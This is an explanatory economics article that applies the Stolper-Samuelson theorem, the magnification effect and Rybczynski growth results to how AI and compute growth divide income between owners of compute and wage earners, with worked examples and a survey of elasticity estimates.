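# The magnification effect and the division of gains from AI between capital owners and wage earners

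## What do the Stolper-Samuelson theorem and the magnification effect say?

The Stolper-Samuelson theorem, a result in international trade theory, concerns an economy that makes two goods with labor and capital. If the price of one good rises relative to the other, the pay of the input used more heavily in making that good buys more, and the pay of the other input buys less. The economist Ronald Jones later compared the sizes of these changes and found that, in percentage terms, one input's pay rises more than both prices, while the other's rises less than both or falls. He called this the "magnification effect."

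Economists developed these results to study tariffs. They matter for artificial intelligence because AI runs on compute (chips, data centers and supporting equipment), which is a kind of capital whose owners earn income from its use. If the price of software changes relative to the price of, say, nursing care, the theorem predicts whether wage earners or owners of compute gain, provided a demanding set of assumptions holds.

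### An economy with two goods

Economists call an input that earns an income a factor of production. Labor earns a wage, and capital earns a rental rate, which is what one unit of capital brings in per period of use, such as the hourly charge for a machine in a data center. The rental rate differs from the machine's purchase price, just as the rent on a flat differs from the flat's price. In the online textbook chapter *The Heckscher-Ohlin (Factor Proportions) Model Overview*, Suranovic calls the income of capital owners "rents". Economists also use "economic rent" to mean income above what is needed to get an input supplied, for example from scarcity or market power. A rental rate may or may not include some economic rent.

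Suppose an economy makes only software and care. Of every $100 it costs to produce software, $30 goes to workers and $70 to owners of compute. For care, $80 goes to workers and $20 to owners of compute. (These round numbers are for illustration.) Software is the compute-intensive good because compute makes up a larger share of its cost than of care's, and care is the labor-intensive good. Factor intensity is relative, so a good with a compute share of 40% would be compute-intensive compared with care but labor-intensive compared with software.

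Competition keeps prices in line with costs. If software sold for more than it cost to make, new firms would enter, hire workers and rent machines, and bid up the wage and the rental rate until the gap closed. LibreTexts' *The Stolper-Samuelson Theorem* describes the result as a zero-profit condition in each industry, meaning that the price of a unit equals the payments to all the factors used to make it. Capital owners still earn the rental rate, since zero profit means only that firms have nothing left over after paying for all the factors they use.

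The model makes several other assumptions. Production has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles output, and the cost of a unit does not depend on the size of the industry. The total amounts of labor and compute are fixed and fully used. Workers and machines can move freely between industries, so the whole economy has one wage and one rental rate. The country is a small open economy, which means it trades with the world but is too small to affect world prices.

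### The tariff question of 1941

*Protection and Real Wages* (Stolper and Samuelson, 1941) examined the argument, made by supporters of American tariffs, that import duties protected American workers from cheap foreign labor. Most economists of the time dismissed this argument. Gottfried Haberler, a leading trade theorist, had listed the fear that trade might harm wages among arguments that "do not merit serious discussion".

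Economists conceded that a tariff on raw silk would help anyone who owned land suited to mulberry trees, and many accepted that free trade might reduce labor's share of national income. But they thought it highly improbable that free trade could make a group as large and mobile as the whole working class poorer in absolute terms. Trade raises a country's total income, and workers buy the imports that it makes cheaper.

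Cheaper imports also made it hard to say whether workers in general gain or lose, because the answer could depend on what they buy. If wages fall by 5%, watches become 10% cheaper and the price of wheat stays the same, a worker who spends heavily on watches gains and one who spends mostly on wheat loses. Stolper and Samuelson avoided this problem by showing that the wage falls when measured in either good. A factor's real return, meaning what its pay can buy, rises or falls unambiguously only if it moves in the same direction in terms of every good.

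Stolper and Samuelson considered a country with plenty of capital that produces wheat, which uses a lot of capital per worker, and watches, which use little. When the country opens to trade, the price of wheat rises relative to that of watches, so wheat growing expands and watchmaking contracts. Watchmaking releases many workers but little capital, and wheat growers would not hire all of those workers at the old wage. The wage therefore falls relative to the rental rate of capital, and employers in both industries use more workers per unit of capital. Under competition, the wage equals the value of what one additional worker adds to output. Because each worker now has less capital to work with, an additional worker adds less output in either industry, so the wage buys less of both goods. A tariff on watches reverses these changes and raises the real wage.

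In this argument, capital per worker falls in both industries while the country's totals of capital and labor stay the same. This is possible because some of the workforce moves into the industry that uses more machines per worker. Suppose the country has 100 workers and 200 machines. Before trade, 50 watchmakers have 1 machine each and 50 farmhands have 3 each. After trade, 20 watchmakers have 0.8 of a machine each and 80 farmhands have 2.3 each, which still adds up to 200 machines.

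Stolper and Samuelson noted that their proof needs both industries to survive. If watchmaking closes altogether, watchmakers' output no longer determines the wage in terms of watches, and any further fall in the price of imported watches only helps workers, as buyers. Whether workers lose on balance then depends on the country. They still found "a grain of truth" in the case for protecting wages, more than Haberler had allowed.

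### The magnification effect

Jones (1965), in *The Structure of Simple General Equilibrium Models*, reached the same result by a shorter route, through costs alone. Zero profit means that for each good

price = (labor per unit × wage) + (compute per unit × rental rate).

The next step is to restate this in percentage changes. Labor makes up 30% of the cost of software, so a 10% rise in the wage adds 3% to that cost. Compute makes up the other 70%, so a 10% rise in the rental rate adds 7%. Using a hat for a percentage change, *w* for the wage and *r* for the rental rate, the two goods give two equations:

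p̂(software) = 0.3 ŵ + 0.7 r̂

p̂(care) = 0.8 ŵ + 0.2 r̂

These equations ignore the fact that firms would use less of whichever factor has become more expensive. Jones showed that this omission does not affect the result for small changes. A firm that has already chosen the cheapest mix of inputs saves almost nothing by shifting that mix slightly, so the relation between prices and pay is the same whether or not firms can adjust.

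In each equation the weights add up to one. Each price change is therefore a weighted average of the change in the wage and the change in the rental rate, and a weighted average has to lie between the things it averages. If the two goods' prices change by different percentages, both of those percentages must fit between ŵ and r̂, one of which is larger than either and one smaller. The cost shares determine which is which. Compute weighs more heavily in software, so when software's price rises faster than care's, the percentage changes line up as

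rental rate > software's price > care's price > wage.

When the price of care rises faster, the order reverses. This ranking is the magnification effect. The Stolper-Samuelson theorem in its usual form is the special case in which only one of the two prices changes.

The special case also shows most clearly why the ranking holds. *Stolper-Samuelson Theorem*, an encyclopedia entry by Neary, explains it with a tariff that raises the price of a labor-intensive good, and the same logic applies to compute. Suppose the price of software rises and pushes up the rental rate, while the price of care stays the same. Care firms now pay more for compute, so they can break even only if the wage falls. Software firms pay that lower wage too, so the rental rate has to rise by more than the price of software for their costs to match the new price.

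### Working through software and care

Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour and a machine rents for $2 an hour. A unit of software takes 1.5 hours of labor and 35 machine-hours. A unit of care takes 4 hours of labor and 10 machine-hours. Each unit costs $100 to produce and sells for $100.

The world price of software now rises to $110, and care stays at $100. At the old wage and rental rate, every unit of software would bring in $10 of profit, so software firms try to expand. Each additional unit of software needs 35 machine-hours and 1.5 hours of labor. The machines have to come from the care industry, which must cut its output by 3.5 units to free them and releases 14 hours of labor as it does. Because firms compete for machines and workers compete for jobs, the rental rate rises and the wage falls until both industries break even again.

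The two equations determine the final wage and rental rate. Care's price has not changed, so 0.8 ŵ + 0.2 r̂ = 0, and in percentage terms the wage falls by a quarter as much as the rental rate rises. Substituting this into software's equation gives 0.7 r̂ − 0.075 r̂ = 10%, so r̂ = 16% and ŵ = −4%. The machine-hour now earns $2.32 and the worker $19.20. Care costs 4 × $19.20 plus 10 × $2.32, which is $100, and software costs 1.5 × $19.20 plus 35 × $2.32, which is $110.

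These figures are exact if the inputs per unit of output are fixed. If firms instead adjusted their mix of labor and compute so that cost shares stayed constant, the rental rate would rise by 16.5% and the wage would fall by 3.7%, so assuming fixed inputs makes little difference to the results.

Purchasing power depends on how pay changes relative to prices. The hourly wage has fallen 4% in dollars, while the price of software has risen 10%.

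| | Software's price rises 10% | Software's price falls 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Care that an hour's wage buys | −4% | +4% |
| Software that an hour's wage buys | −12.7% | +15.6% |
| Care that a machine-hour's rental buys | +16% | −16% |
| Software that a machine-hour's rental buys | +5.5% | −6.7% |

The right-hand column shows that cheaper software helps workers in this economy, contrary to a common intuition about AI. They pay less for software and also earn a higher wage, while owners of compute can buy less of both goods. This result depends on software being the compute-intensive good. If software firms spent most of their money on programmers, and care firms most of theirs on equipment, cheaper software would lower the real wage. The reason for the lower price also matters. The calculation fits a country that can suddenly buy software for less on the world market while its own production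 methods stay the same, whereas better technology at home would change the cost equations.

Both prices can change at once. If the price of software rises by 10% and the price of care by 5%, then according to the equations the rental rate rises by 13% and the wage by 3%. Workers earn more dollars but can buy less of both goods. A rising money wage is therefore not evidence against the theorem, and a test has to compare wages with the prices of goods.

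The magnification is stronger when the two industries' cost shares are closer together. Smith and Wood (2023), in *Theoretical Underpinnings of 'Land Abundance, Openness, and Industrialization'*, restate Jones's result that the gap between the percentage changes in the two factors' pay equals the gap between the percentage changes in the two prices, divided by the difference between the industries' cost shares. Compute's share is 70% in software and 20% in care, so a price gap of 10 points is divided by 0.5 and becomes a pay gap of 20 points. The textbook chapter *The Magnification Effect for Prices* gives an example with closer capital shares, 80% in steel and 60% in clothing. A 50% rise in the price of clothing, the labor-intensive good, triples the wage and halves the rental rate.

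The multiplier grows without limit as the cost shares draw closer together. Gulotty warns in *The Stolper–Samuelson Theorem*, an interactive teaching page, that magnification becomes extreme when the intensities are nearly equal. Enormous swings in pay should not be expected, however, because when two industries use almost the same mix of inputs, a small change in relative prices is enough to make one of them unprofitable. Once that industry has closed, the two equations no longer both hold, so the ranking of the changes is more reliable than their size.

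### Where trade comes in

Jones derives changes in pay from changes in prices, without mentioning trade. Yet the theorem is best known as a statement about who wins and loses from trade. Dutt (2025), in *The Stolper-Samuelson Theorem and Its Applications*, gives both a popular and a precise form. In the popular form, free trade hurts a country's scarce factor and protection helps it. The precise form is about relative prices and real returns, and Dutt notes that it is not directly about trade.

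Getting from the precise form of the theorem to the popular one requires a theory of how trade changes prices, which the Swedish economists Eli Heckscher and Bertil Ohlin supplied. A factor is abundant in a country if the country has more of it, relative to other factors, than its trading partners do, and scarce if it has less. The United States may have both more workers and more machines than France, but capital is abundant there only if it has more machines per worker. In Suranovic's account, a country with abundant capital makes capital-intensive goods cheaply before it trades. Once trade opens, its firms export those goods to the country where they sell for more, so the price rises at home and falls abroad until the two prices are equal.

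Together, these two pieces give the popular version of the theorem. A compute-abundant country exports software, which becomes more expensive there than before trade, so the real rental rate rises and the real wage falls. Suranovic points out that workers in the expanding export industry lose along with all other workers, because they all compete in a single labor market. In the compute-poor partner, software becomes cheaper, and workers gain at the expense of those who own the country's few machines.

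Stolper and Samuelson recognized that the link from prices to pay can hold even if trade does not move prices in the way that Heckscher and Ohlin described. Trade may not do so if countries differ in their technology or if their factors are not really comparable. Price changes would still affect pay as the theorem describes, but economists could no longer identify the loser in advance as the "scarce" factor. Evidence that trade has raised inequality in a poor country, where labor is abundant, may therefore count against the Heckscher-Ohlin step but not against the theorem itself.

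Prices can also change for reasons unrelated to trade. Jones worked through the case of a subsidy. If a government pays software firms 10% on top of an unchanged market price, they receive $110 for what sold at $100. As in the worked example, the return to compute rises 16% and wages fall 4%. The subsidy passes through the firms to the owners of compute, who also gain at the expense of workers. Four decades later, in *Protection and Real Wages*, a history of the theorem, Jones (2006) drew the political lesson that, in competitive models with enough goods, a government can raise the real return of any factor it likes by changing relative prices, without openly paying that factor anything.

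Stolper and Samuelson argued that, as long as a country cannot influence world prices, the gain that free trade brings to one factor exceeds the loss to the other, so the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. They therefore did not think they had made a case for tariffs. In the software example, suppose the country has a national income of 100, of which software production accounts for 40 and care for 60. Wages then come to 60 and capital income to 40. Suppose also that everyone spends 30% of their income on software and the country exports the rest of the software it produces. When the world price of software rises by 10%, wages fall to 57.6 and capital income rises to 46.4. To go on buying what they bought before, workers would need 61.8 and owners of compute would need 41.2. Workers are therefore short by 4.2, while owners have 5.2 to spare. A transfer of 4.2 would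 leave workers no worse off and owners 1 ahead, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that anyone will make it.

### What "long run" means

Textbooks describe the Stolper-Samuelson theorem as a long-run result, meaning that it applies once both labor and capital can change industry. *Dynamic Income Redistribution and Trade*, another textbook chapter, defines the short run as the period in which neither can move, and the medium run as the period in which workers can move but capital cannot. Neary likewise treats the model in which some factors are stuck in one industry as describing the short run, with the Stolper-Samuelson predictions holding again once those factors become mobile. Edward Leamer, in *In Search of Stolper-Samuelson Effects on U.S. Wages*, describes the time span as long enough for workers and capital to detach completely from their original sectors.

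The total amount of capital stays fixed throughout this long run. Machines move from care to software, but nobody builds new ones in response to the higher rental rate. In ordinary speech and in growth theory, the long run is the period in which people do build new machines. Richard Baldwin objected to the theorem on this ground in *The Stolper-Samuelson Theorem Reconsidered*. A tariff can affect how much capital a country eventually holds, and once the capital stock responds, the theorem incorrectly predicts the tariff's long-run effect on wages and returns to capital, even with two goods and two factors.

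The distinction matters more for compute than for most kinds of capital, because compute fits the assumption that machines can change their use better than the assumption that their number is fixed. A general-purpose server can switch from one customer's work to another's almost at once, so the theorem's long run could be short for capital. It would be longer for workers, since a programmer can't become a nurse in a month. But the number of machines is not fixed, because companies keep adding chips and data centers.

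### Wages, rental rates, incomes and shares

Disputes about who gains from AI often run together four quantities that can move in different directions.

- The real wage is what an hour of work can buy.
- The rental rate is what one unit of capital earns per period of use. Like the wage, it has a real value once one compares it with the prices of goods.
- Capital income is the total that all owners of capital receive, or the rental rate multiplied by the number of units in use.
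- The labor share is the fraction of total income that goes to workers.

The theorem concerns the real wage and the real rental rate. In the 1941 setting, these also determine how total factor incomes and the labor share change. Stolper and Samuelson observed that with full employment and fixed total amounts of labor and capital, total wages are proportional to the wage rate, and capital income is proportional to the rental rate. In the country with an income of 100, a rise in the price of software lowers both the wage rate and total wages by 4%, and raises both the rental rate and capital income by 16%. Wages are now 57.6 out of a total income of 104, so the labor share falls from 60% to about 55%.

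When the totals can change, these measures can move in different directions. If the amount of compute doubled and the rental rate fell by 30%, each machine would earn less, but capital income would be 40% higher. Profits can therefore boom at companies that own compute even as the return on each unit falls. Similarly, if national income grew from 100 to 130 while the wage bill of an unchanged workforce rose from 60 to 66, the labor share would fall from 60% to 51% even though every worker's pay rose by 10%.

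The four measures do not sort people into classes. Suranovic counts anyone who holds shares in a company as an owner of capital, and that includes many wage earners. A fall in the real wage is a fall in their real pay, which is only part of their income.

### The assumptions behind the result

The cost equations show where AI could upset the prediction. They contain the prices of the two goods, the wage, the rental rate and the amounts of labor and compute used per unit, but not the total amount of compute. In a small open economy that makes both goods, the prices of the goods alone determine the wage and the rental rate, so a larger stock of machines can affect pay only if it changes those prices or closes an industry. More machines could change prices in a country large enough to move the world price of software, or in the world as a whole, which has no outside prices to take as given.

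The theorem holds technology constant, represented here by the amounts of labor and compute per unit. But AI is a new technology, and it may lower the cost of software far more than the cost of care, or reduce the need for labor far more than the need for machines. Stolper and Samuelson warned that inferences about tariffs do not carry over to innovations.

The equations also treat labor and compute as separate factors, with each good needing some of both. If a machine can do everything a care worker does, the wage is no longer set independently, because no employer will pay a person more than the machine would cost. The equations also include only two factors. Stolper and Samuelson's result holds with any number of goods, but they admitted that a third factor would "seriously modify the inevitability" of their conclusions. Treating labor as a single factor ignores that nurses, programmers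 and electricians earn different wages and that AI is unlikely to affect them in the same way.

The theorem also assumes that firms make zero profit and that the country makes both goods. If profits were not zero, a firm with few rivals could keep part of the gains as economic rent, and a higher price for software might not reach the owners of machines or the workers at all. A country that imports all its AI has no software industry whose costs could tie the wage to the price of software, and the effect on its workers depends largely on what they pay for the imports.

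## Do owners of compute gain when compute becomes abundant?

The simplest way to picture the spread of AI is as growth in the stock of compute. Suppose that the software-and-care economy, where compute is the only kind of capital, acquires 10% more compute, while firms' production methods and the size of the workforce stay the same. The popular version of the Stolper-Samuelson theorem, that free trade benefits a country's abundant factor, does not imply that the owners of compute gain as compute becomes abundant.

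### Being abundant and becoming abundant

The popular claim that owners of abundant compute gain is about what happens when a country opens to trade. Abundance had kept the price of software low at home, and owners of compute gain because trade raises that price.

There is no such rise in the price of software when a country that already trades adds machines. The world price stays the same if the country is small and falls if the whole world adds machines, so neither case raises earnings per machine.

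### A small country that makes both goods

Suppose a small open economy makes 40 units of software and 60 units of care. Each unit sells for $100 on the world market. At a wage of $20 an hour and a rental rate of $2 per machine-hour, producing them takes 300 hours of labor and 2,000 machine-hours.

The stock of compute then grows by 10%, which adds 200 machine-hours. Software firms want them, but each additional unit of software also takes 1.5 hours of labor, and everyone already has a job, so the labor has to come from care. Reducing care output by 2.4 units frees 9.6 hours of labor and 24 machine-hours. Together with the 200 new machine-hours, that is enough for 6.4 more units of software. Software output rises by 16% and care output falls by 4%.

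The economist Tadeusz Rybczynski published the general result in 1955. At constant goods prices, growth in one factor raises the output of the good that uses it intensively by a larger percentage, and reduces the output of the other good. Jones showed that this Rybczynski theorem is the mirror image of the Stolper-Samuelson theorem, with factor supplies and outputs in place of goods prices and pay. If both factors grow but compute grows faster, the growth rates line up as

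software output > compute > labor > care output.

The gap between the two outputs' growth rates equals the gap between the two factors' growth rates (10 percentage points) divided by the difference between software's share of the country's machines (70%) and its share of the workforce (20%). That is 10 divided by 0.5, or 20 percentage points.

The wage and the rental rate of compute do not change, because here they depend only on the prices of goods. Firms therefore have no reason to change their mix of labor and compute, and the calculation holds for large increases in compute as well as small ones.

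Capital income still rises by 10%, from $4,000 to $4,400, because there are more machines to rent out. Total wages stay at $6,000, so labor's share of income falls from 60% to about 58%, though no worker loses anything. The people who already owned machines gain nothing either, because all the extra income goes to whoever owns the new ones.

This pattern lasts until the economy stops producing care. Software uses about 23 machine-hours per hour of labor and care uses 2.5, and the economy can employ everyone and every machine only if its overall ratio lies between these two. That ratio starts at 6.7 and reaches 23 when compute has grown to 3.5 times its original amount, at which point all 300 hours of labor go into software. After that, software firms will use additional machines only if compute becomes cheaper relative to labor. Factor supplies then affect pay, or "come into their own," as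 Jones puts it. If software firms' elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is 1, another 10% of compute raises the wage by about 7% and lowers the rental rate by about 3%, with both goods' prices unchanged.

Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, estimate that the American stock of AI capital, adjusted for chip quality, grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024. At that pace, a 3.5-fold increase takes about two years. But AI capital is still worth less than 5% as much as the country's structures, so this growth has changed the overall ratio of capital to labor far less than it would in the example.

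The example also assumes that the country can import care at a fixed world price, which is unrealistic for most nursing. If local workers have to provide the care, a shrinking care industry creates a shortage, which raises both the price of care and the wage. Wages then depend on the domestic market, as they do in an economy without trade.

### A closed economy

The world cannot export its surplus software. If compute grows by 10% worldwide, software firms again try to expand and care firms to contract, but buyers will take the additional software only at a lower relative price. The lower price reduces the rental rate relative to the wage, by the price-side magnification effect. Firms in both industries then use more machines per worker and consumers buy more software, both of which absorb some of the new compute. The relative price stops falling when all the machines are in use and buyers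 want everything firms produce.

Jones reduced this process to one formula for the percentage changes in the wage and the rental rate:

ŵ − r̂ = (growth of compute − growth of labor) / σ.

Here σ is the economy-wide elasticity of substitution between compute and labor. Jones defines it as the percentage increase in compute per worker needed to raise the wage by 1% relative to the rental rate. If σ is large, additional compute is easy to put to use, so the wage barely changes relative to the rental rate. If σ is small, the rental rate has to fall a lot before anyone will use the additional compute.

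The economy-wide elasticity is a weighted average of three others. Two describe how readily firms in each industry replace labor with compute when compute becomes cheaper. The third describes how readily consumers replace care with software when software becomes cheaper. In Jones's formula the weights depend on cost shares and on where each factor works, and they always add up to one. For the software-and-care economy, they give

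σ = 0.35 × (substitution in software) + 0.40 × (substitution in care) + 0.25 × (substitution by consumers).

Even if no firm could change its mix of inputs, the economy-wide elasticity would be above zero, because consumers could shift their spending toward the good that uses more compute. If the consumers' elasticity were 1, the economy-wide elasticity would be 0.25.

Falling prices also narrow the gap in output growth. At constant prices, software output grew 20 points faster than care output. In the closed economy, the gap is 10 points (the growth of compute), times 0.5 (the difference in cost shares), times the consumers' elasticity divided by σ, the economy-wide elasticity. If those two elasticities are equal, software outgrows care by only 5 points, which is less than the growth of compute. Jones found that the magnification of outputs always disappears when the consumers' elasticity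 is no greater than σ. In this example, if firms in both industries have the same elasticity, outputs are magnified only if the consumers' elasticity is more than three times the firms'.

Most countries lie between the two cases. Smith and Wood model them by assuming that home and foreign versions of a good are close but imperfect substitutes. When home-made software becomes slightly cheaper, buyers switch to it more readily from foreign software than from care. Demand is therefore more responsive in a more open economy, so its pay changes less when its compute grows. Suppose the elasticity within each industry is 1. If the demand elasticity is also 1, 10% more compute raises the wage by 10% relative to the rental rate. If openness raises the demand elasticity to 9, σ becomes 3 and the relative wage rises by only about 3%. The small open economy is the extreme case, in which demand is so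 responsive that pay does not change.

The closed economy is probably the better guide for compute, because many countries are adding machines at the same time. The fall in the world price of software also raises real wages in a small country through trade, even if that country has built no data centers, as long as it makes both goods.

### Return per machine and total capital income

Suppose the closed economy has an elasticity of 2 and labor earns 60% of income. Compute grows by 10%, so the wage rises by 5% relative to the rental rate. To split this gap into two separate changes, one more condition is needed. Everything that buyers pay for goods goes to workers or to owners of compute. If the average price of goods stays the same, the changes in pay, weighted by income shares, must average zero:

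0.6 ŵ + 0.4 r̂ = 0.

The real wage therefore rises by about 2% and the rental rate falls by about 3%. The price of software falls by 1.5% and the price of care rises by 1%. The magnification effect applies here too and favors wage earners, who can buy more of both goods, while machine owners can buy less of both with the rental on a machine.

As a group, owners of compute have 10% more machines, each earning 3% less, so their total income still rises by about 7%. Someone who had one machine and hasn't bought another earns 3% less. A company that doubled its fleet while the world's stock grew by 10% earns almost twice as much rental income, before subtracting the cost of buying the machines.

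Labor's share falls even though wages rise, because total income grows faster than the wage. Compute earns 40% of income, so 10% more compute adds about 4% to output, while the wage rises by only 2%. If total income starts at 100, wages go from 60 to about 61 and capital income from 40 to about 43, so labor's share falls from 60% to just under 59%.

When compute per worker rises, capital's share of income grows if the elasticity is above 1, and labor's share grows if it is below 1. The ratio of capital income to total wages equals compute per worker multiplied by the rental rate relative to the wage. If compute per worker rises by 10% and the elasticity is 1, the relative rental rate falls by 10% and the ratio stays the same. The relative rental rate falls by less than 10% if the elasticity is higher and by more if it is lower.

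Capital owners' total income has a different threshold. In this economy, more compute reduces that income if the elasticity of substitution is below labor's share of 0.6, because the rental rate then falls by a larger percentage than the stock of machines grows. The table shows the effects of 10% more compute, assuming the elasticity stays constant.

| Economy-wide elasticity | Real wage | Real rental rate | Total capital income | Labor share (60% before) |
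|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +13% | −18% | −10% | 65% |
| 0.6 | +6% | −9% | 0% | 62% |
| 1 | +4% | −6% | +4% | 60% |
| 2 | +2% | −3% | +7% | 59% |

The real wage rises in every row. With only two factors and constant technology, more compute per worker cannot lower it, although the gain shrinks toward zero as the elasticity grows.

A third factor of production weakens that guarantee. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango 2026) models an economy with labor, AI capital and ordinary physical capital. With an elasticity of 2 between labor and AI, and with hours and physical capital held fixed, 10% more AI capital raises output by 1.38% and the wage by only 0.35%. The rental rate of AI falls by 4.65%, and labor's share falls by about 1% of its initial value. AI and labor both use the fixed stock of physical capital, so if they are close enough substitutes, more AI lowers the value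 of an additional worker. In this model, more AI still lowers labor's share once the elasticity exceeds 1, and it lowers the wage itself once the elasticity exceeds about 3.

### How large is the elasticity?

Most research on this question covers capital of every kind. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, by Havranek, Gechert and colleagues, collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9. It attributes this relatively high average to publication bias, comparisons between countries, and methods that ignore how firms choose how much capital to use. Estimates free of these problems average 0.3. Yango's summary of the literature includes a survey centered on 0.4 to 0.6, estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 built up from firms' behavior, and an estimate of about 1.3 from Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who used it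 to explain the fall in labor's share of income.

At an estimate of 0.3, building more compute would reduce both its owners' combined income and their share, while at 1.3 it would raise both. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) attributes the disagreement largely to differences in method and in the assumptions researchers use to separate cause from effect. It also expresses doubt that any such figure is informative about AI, since "capital" covers too many different things.

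Separating software from other capital has not settled the question. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Aum and Shin) uses data on Korean firms and establishments and finds an elasticity of substitution with labor of 0.6 for equipment and 1.6 for software. It attributes two-thirds of the fall in Korea's labor share between 1990 and 2018 to software, and half of that effect to rising markups (the margins firms charge above cost), which the competitive model leaves out. *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital* (Jerbashian, 2026) likewise finds that information technology and intellectual property together substitute for labor strongly enough to reduce labor's share, while traditional capital does the reverse. In that study, the overall elasticity is below 1 but rises over time.

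Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in a paper with the same title as Aum and Shin's, *Is Software Eating the World?* They studied nine industries in twelve rich countries from 1998 to 2019, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.54 between capital and labor, 0.82 between information technology and all other inputs, and 0.39 between software and all other inputs. When they simulate a future in which information technology becomes 10% cheaper every year, labor's share rises. They left out the software industry itself, where substitution may work differently. They also note that unrecorded cloud spending and quality improvements probably push such estimates down, and that AI could change how firms combine tasks, in which case elasticities from earlier decades would no longer apply.

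There are few estimates for AI itself. Luduvice and Pinheiro find an elasticity of about 0.89 between AI capital and a bundle of equipment and highly skilled labor. This is close enough to 1 that more AI capital would barely change how income divides between AI capital and the bundle. Because the bundle includes equipment, the estimate does not isolate substitution between AI and workers, and AI's weight in their production function is only about 2.4%.

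Their price data also show why the elasticity is hard to measure. Adjusted for quality, AI chips became about 27% cheaper each year between 2013 and 2024. If that average rate applied from 2018, the market value of the AI capital stock rose roughly sixfold by 2024 even as its price fell. That rise would imply an elasticity far above 1 if lower prices alone had caused it, but firms also discovered new uses for the chips in those years. The formula holds technology constant, and new uses are a change in technology, so an estimate has to separate their effect from that of lower prices.

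Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how research compute per employee changed at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Their basic model gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of 2.58. A second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in scale to the largest current models. Those models kept growing, so each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate drops to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that compute and researchers are useful only in fixed proportions. Both estimates rest on 27 observations and the coarse assumption that every company's research compute was always one-third of its training compute.

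Under Jones's weights, the outcome depends heavily on which model is right. If the whole software industry resembled these companies, and the elasticities in care and among consumers were both 0.5, the first estimate would imply an economy-wide elasticity of about 1.2, and more compute would reduce labor's share. A software elasticity of zero would instead imply an economy-wide elasticity of about 0.3, and owners of compute would earn less in total as compute became more abundant.

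Estimates are even scarcer for other parts of the world. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models labor markets in developing countries, tries values from 0.8 to 1.6 because no direct estimates for AI exist for Latin America.

The elasticity may not be fixed. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that must pay to train or fine-tune an AI model before automating a task, whatever the volume of work. Automation therefore becomes profitable first for high-volume tasks, and the ease of replacing labor with AI depends on each task's scale. The paper applies this framework to computer vision, basing costs on a fine-tuning experiment and recent declines in compute prices. It projects that automation will reach 23% of American firms, accounting for 60% of employment, by 2035, and that labor's share will fall at first and later recover.

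## What happens when AI raises productivity in one country or across the world?

Adding compute leaves firms' production methods unchanged, but AI also changes those methods. A software firm that gives its programmers an AI coding tool may produce more software with the same workers and machines. The cost equations behind the magnification effect assume fixed technology, so they need another term to account for this change. Jones added that term in the last part of his 1965 paper, which shows that a new technology's effect on pay depends on which industry it improves, which factor of production it saves, and how buyers respond to the lower cost.

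### The industry effect and the factor effect

Suppose better methods cut the cost of a unit of software by 10% at the old wage and rental rate. Software firms then have the same room to pay more for workers and machines as if their price had risen by 10%. Productivity growth, measured as this percentage fall in cost at unchanged pay, therefore joins the price change in each equation:

0.3 ŵ + 0.7 r̂ = p̂(software) + productivity growth in software

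0.8 ŵ + 0.2 r̂ = p̂(care) + productivity growth in care

Jones called the gap between the two industries' productivity growth the "differential industry effect." If prices do not change, this gap works exactly like a gap between the two industries' price changes and favors the factor that the faster-improving industry uses intensively.

New methods also change how much labor and compute the economy needs. Labor saving is the percentage by which firms could cut their total use of labor while making the same goods at the same rates of pay, with each industry weighted by its share of the workforce. Compute saving is defined in the same way. Workers whom firms no longer need must find jobs, just as new workers must, so labor saving has the same effect on relative pay as growth of the workforce. The "differential factor effect" is labor saving minus compute saving.

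For the software-and-care economy, with the total amounts of labor and compute fixed and no outside trade, Jones's formula becomes

ŵ − r̂ = −[(labor saving − compute saving) + 0.5 × σ_D × (software's productivity growth − care's)] / σ.

Here σ is again the economy-wide elasticity, and σ_D is the consumers' elasticity, one of its three components. The 0.5 is software's 70% share of the machines minus its 20% share of the workforce. The wage falls relative to the rental rate if the new technology mainly saves labor or mainly improves the compute-intensive industry.

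### A 10% productivity gain in software

Suppose AI lets software firms make 11 units with the labor and compute that used to make 10, while productivity in care stays the same. Economists call the software gain neutral because, at unchanged input prices, it reduces the labor and compute needed per unit by the same proportion.

If AI raises productivity in software by 10% in a small open economy, software still sells for $100 on the world market, so the inputs that used to bring in $100 now bring in $110. The rental rate rises 16% and the wage falls 4%, as they did when the world price rose to $110. Workers lose less than they did then because software hasn't become more expensive, but an hour's wage still buys 4% less of each good, even though the country as a whole is richer.

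If the price of software falls by 10%, the fall offsets the rise in productivity, and neither the wage nor the rental rate changes in dollars. (The exact figure is 9.1%, which brings the revenue from the old inputs back to $100. Adding percentages is accurate only for small changes.) Workers and owners of compute both gain as buyers, because software is cheaper and care costs the same.

When the price of software falls 15%, software firms lose more from the lower price than they gain from the new technology, so the rental rate on machines falls 8% and the wage rises 2%. An owner can then buy about 7% more software with the rental on one machine-hour, but 8% less care.

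The table gives these cases and one in between. The real changes are for people who spend 40% of their income on software, which is also software's share of production.

| Software's price | Wage | Rental rate | Real wage | Real rental rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | −4% | +16% | −4% | +16% |
| −5% | −2% | +8% | 0% | +10% |
| −10% | 0% | 0% | +4% | +4% |
| −15% | +2% | −8% | +8% | −2% |

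For these buyers, any price fall between 5% and about 13% makes both workers and owners of compute better off. Cheaper software partly protects whichever group does worse, and there is no such protection if the world price does not change.

How far the price falls depends mainly on demand. If the consumers' elasticity is 1, people spend the same share of their income on software whatever its price. The price then falls by as much as productivity rises, and the industry makes 10% more software with its existing workers and machines. Nobody has to change industry, so relative pay stays the same.

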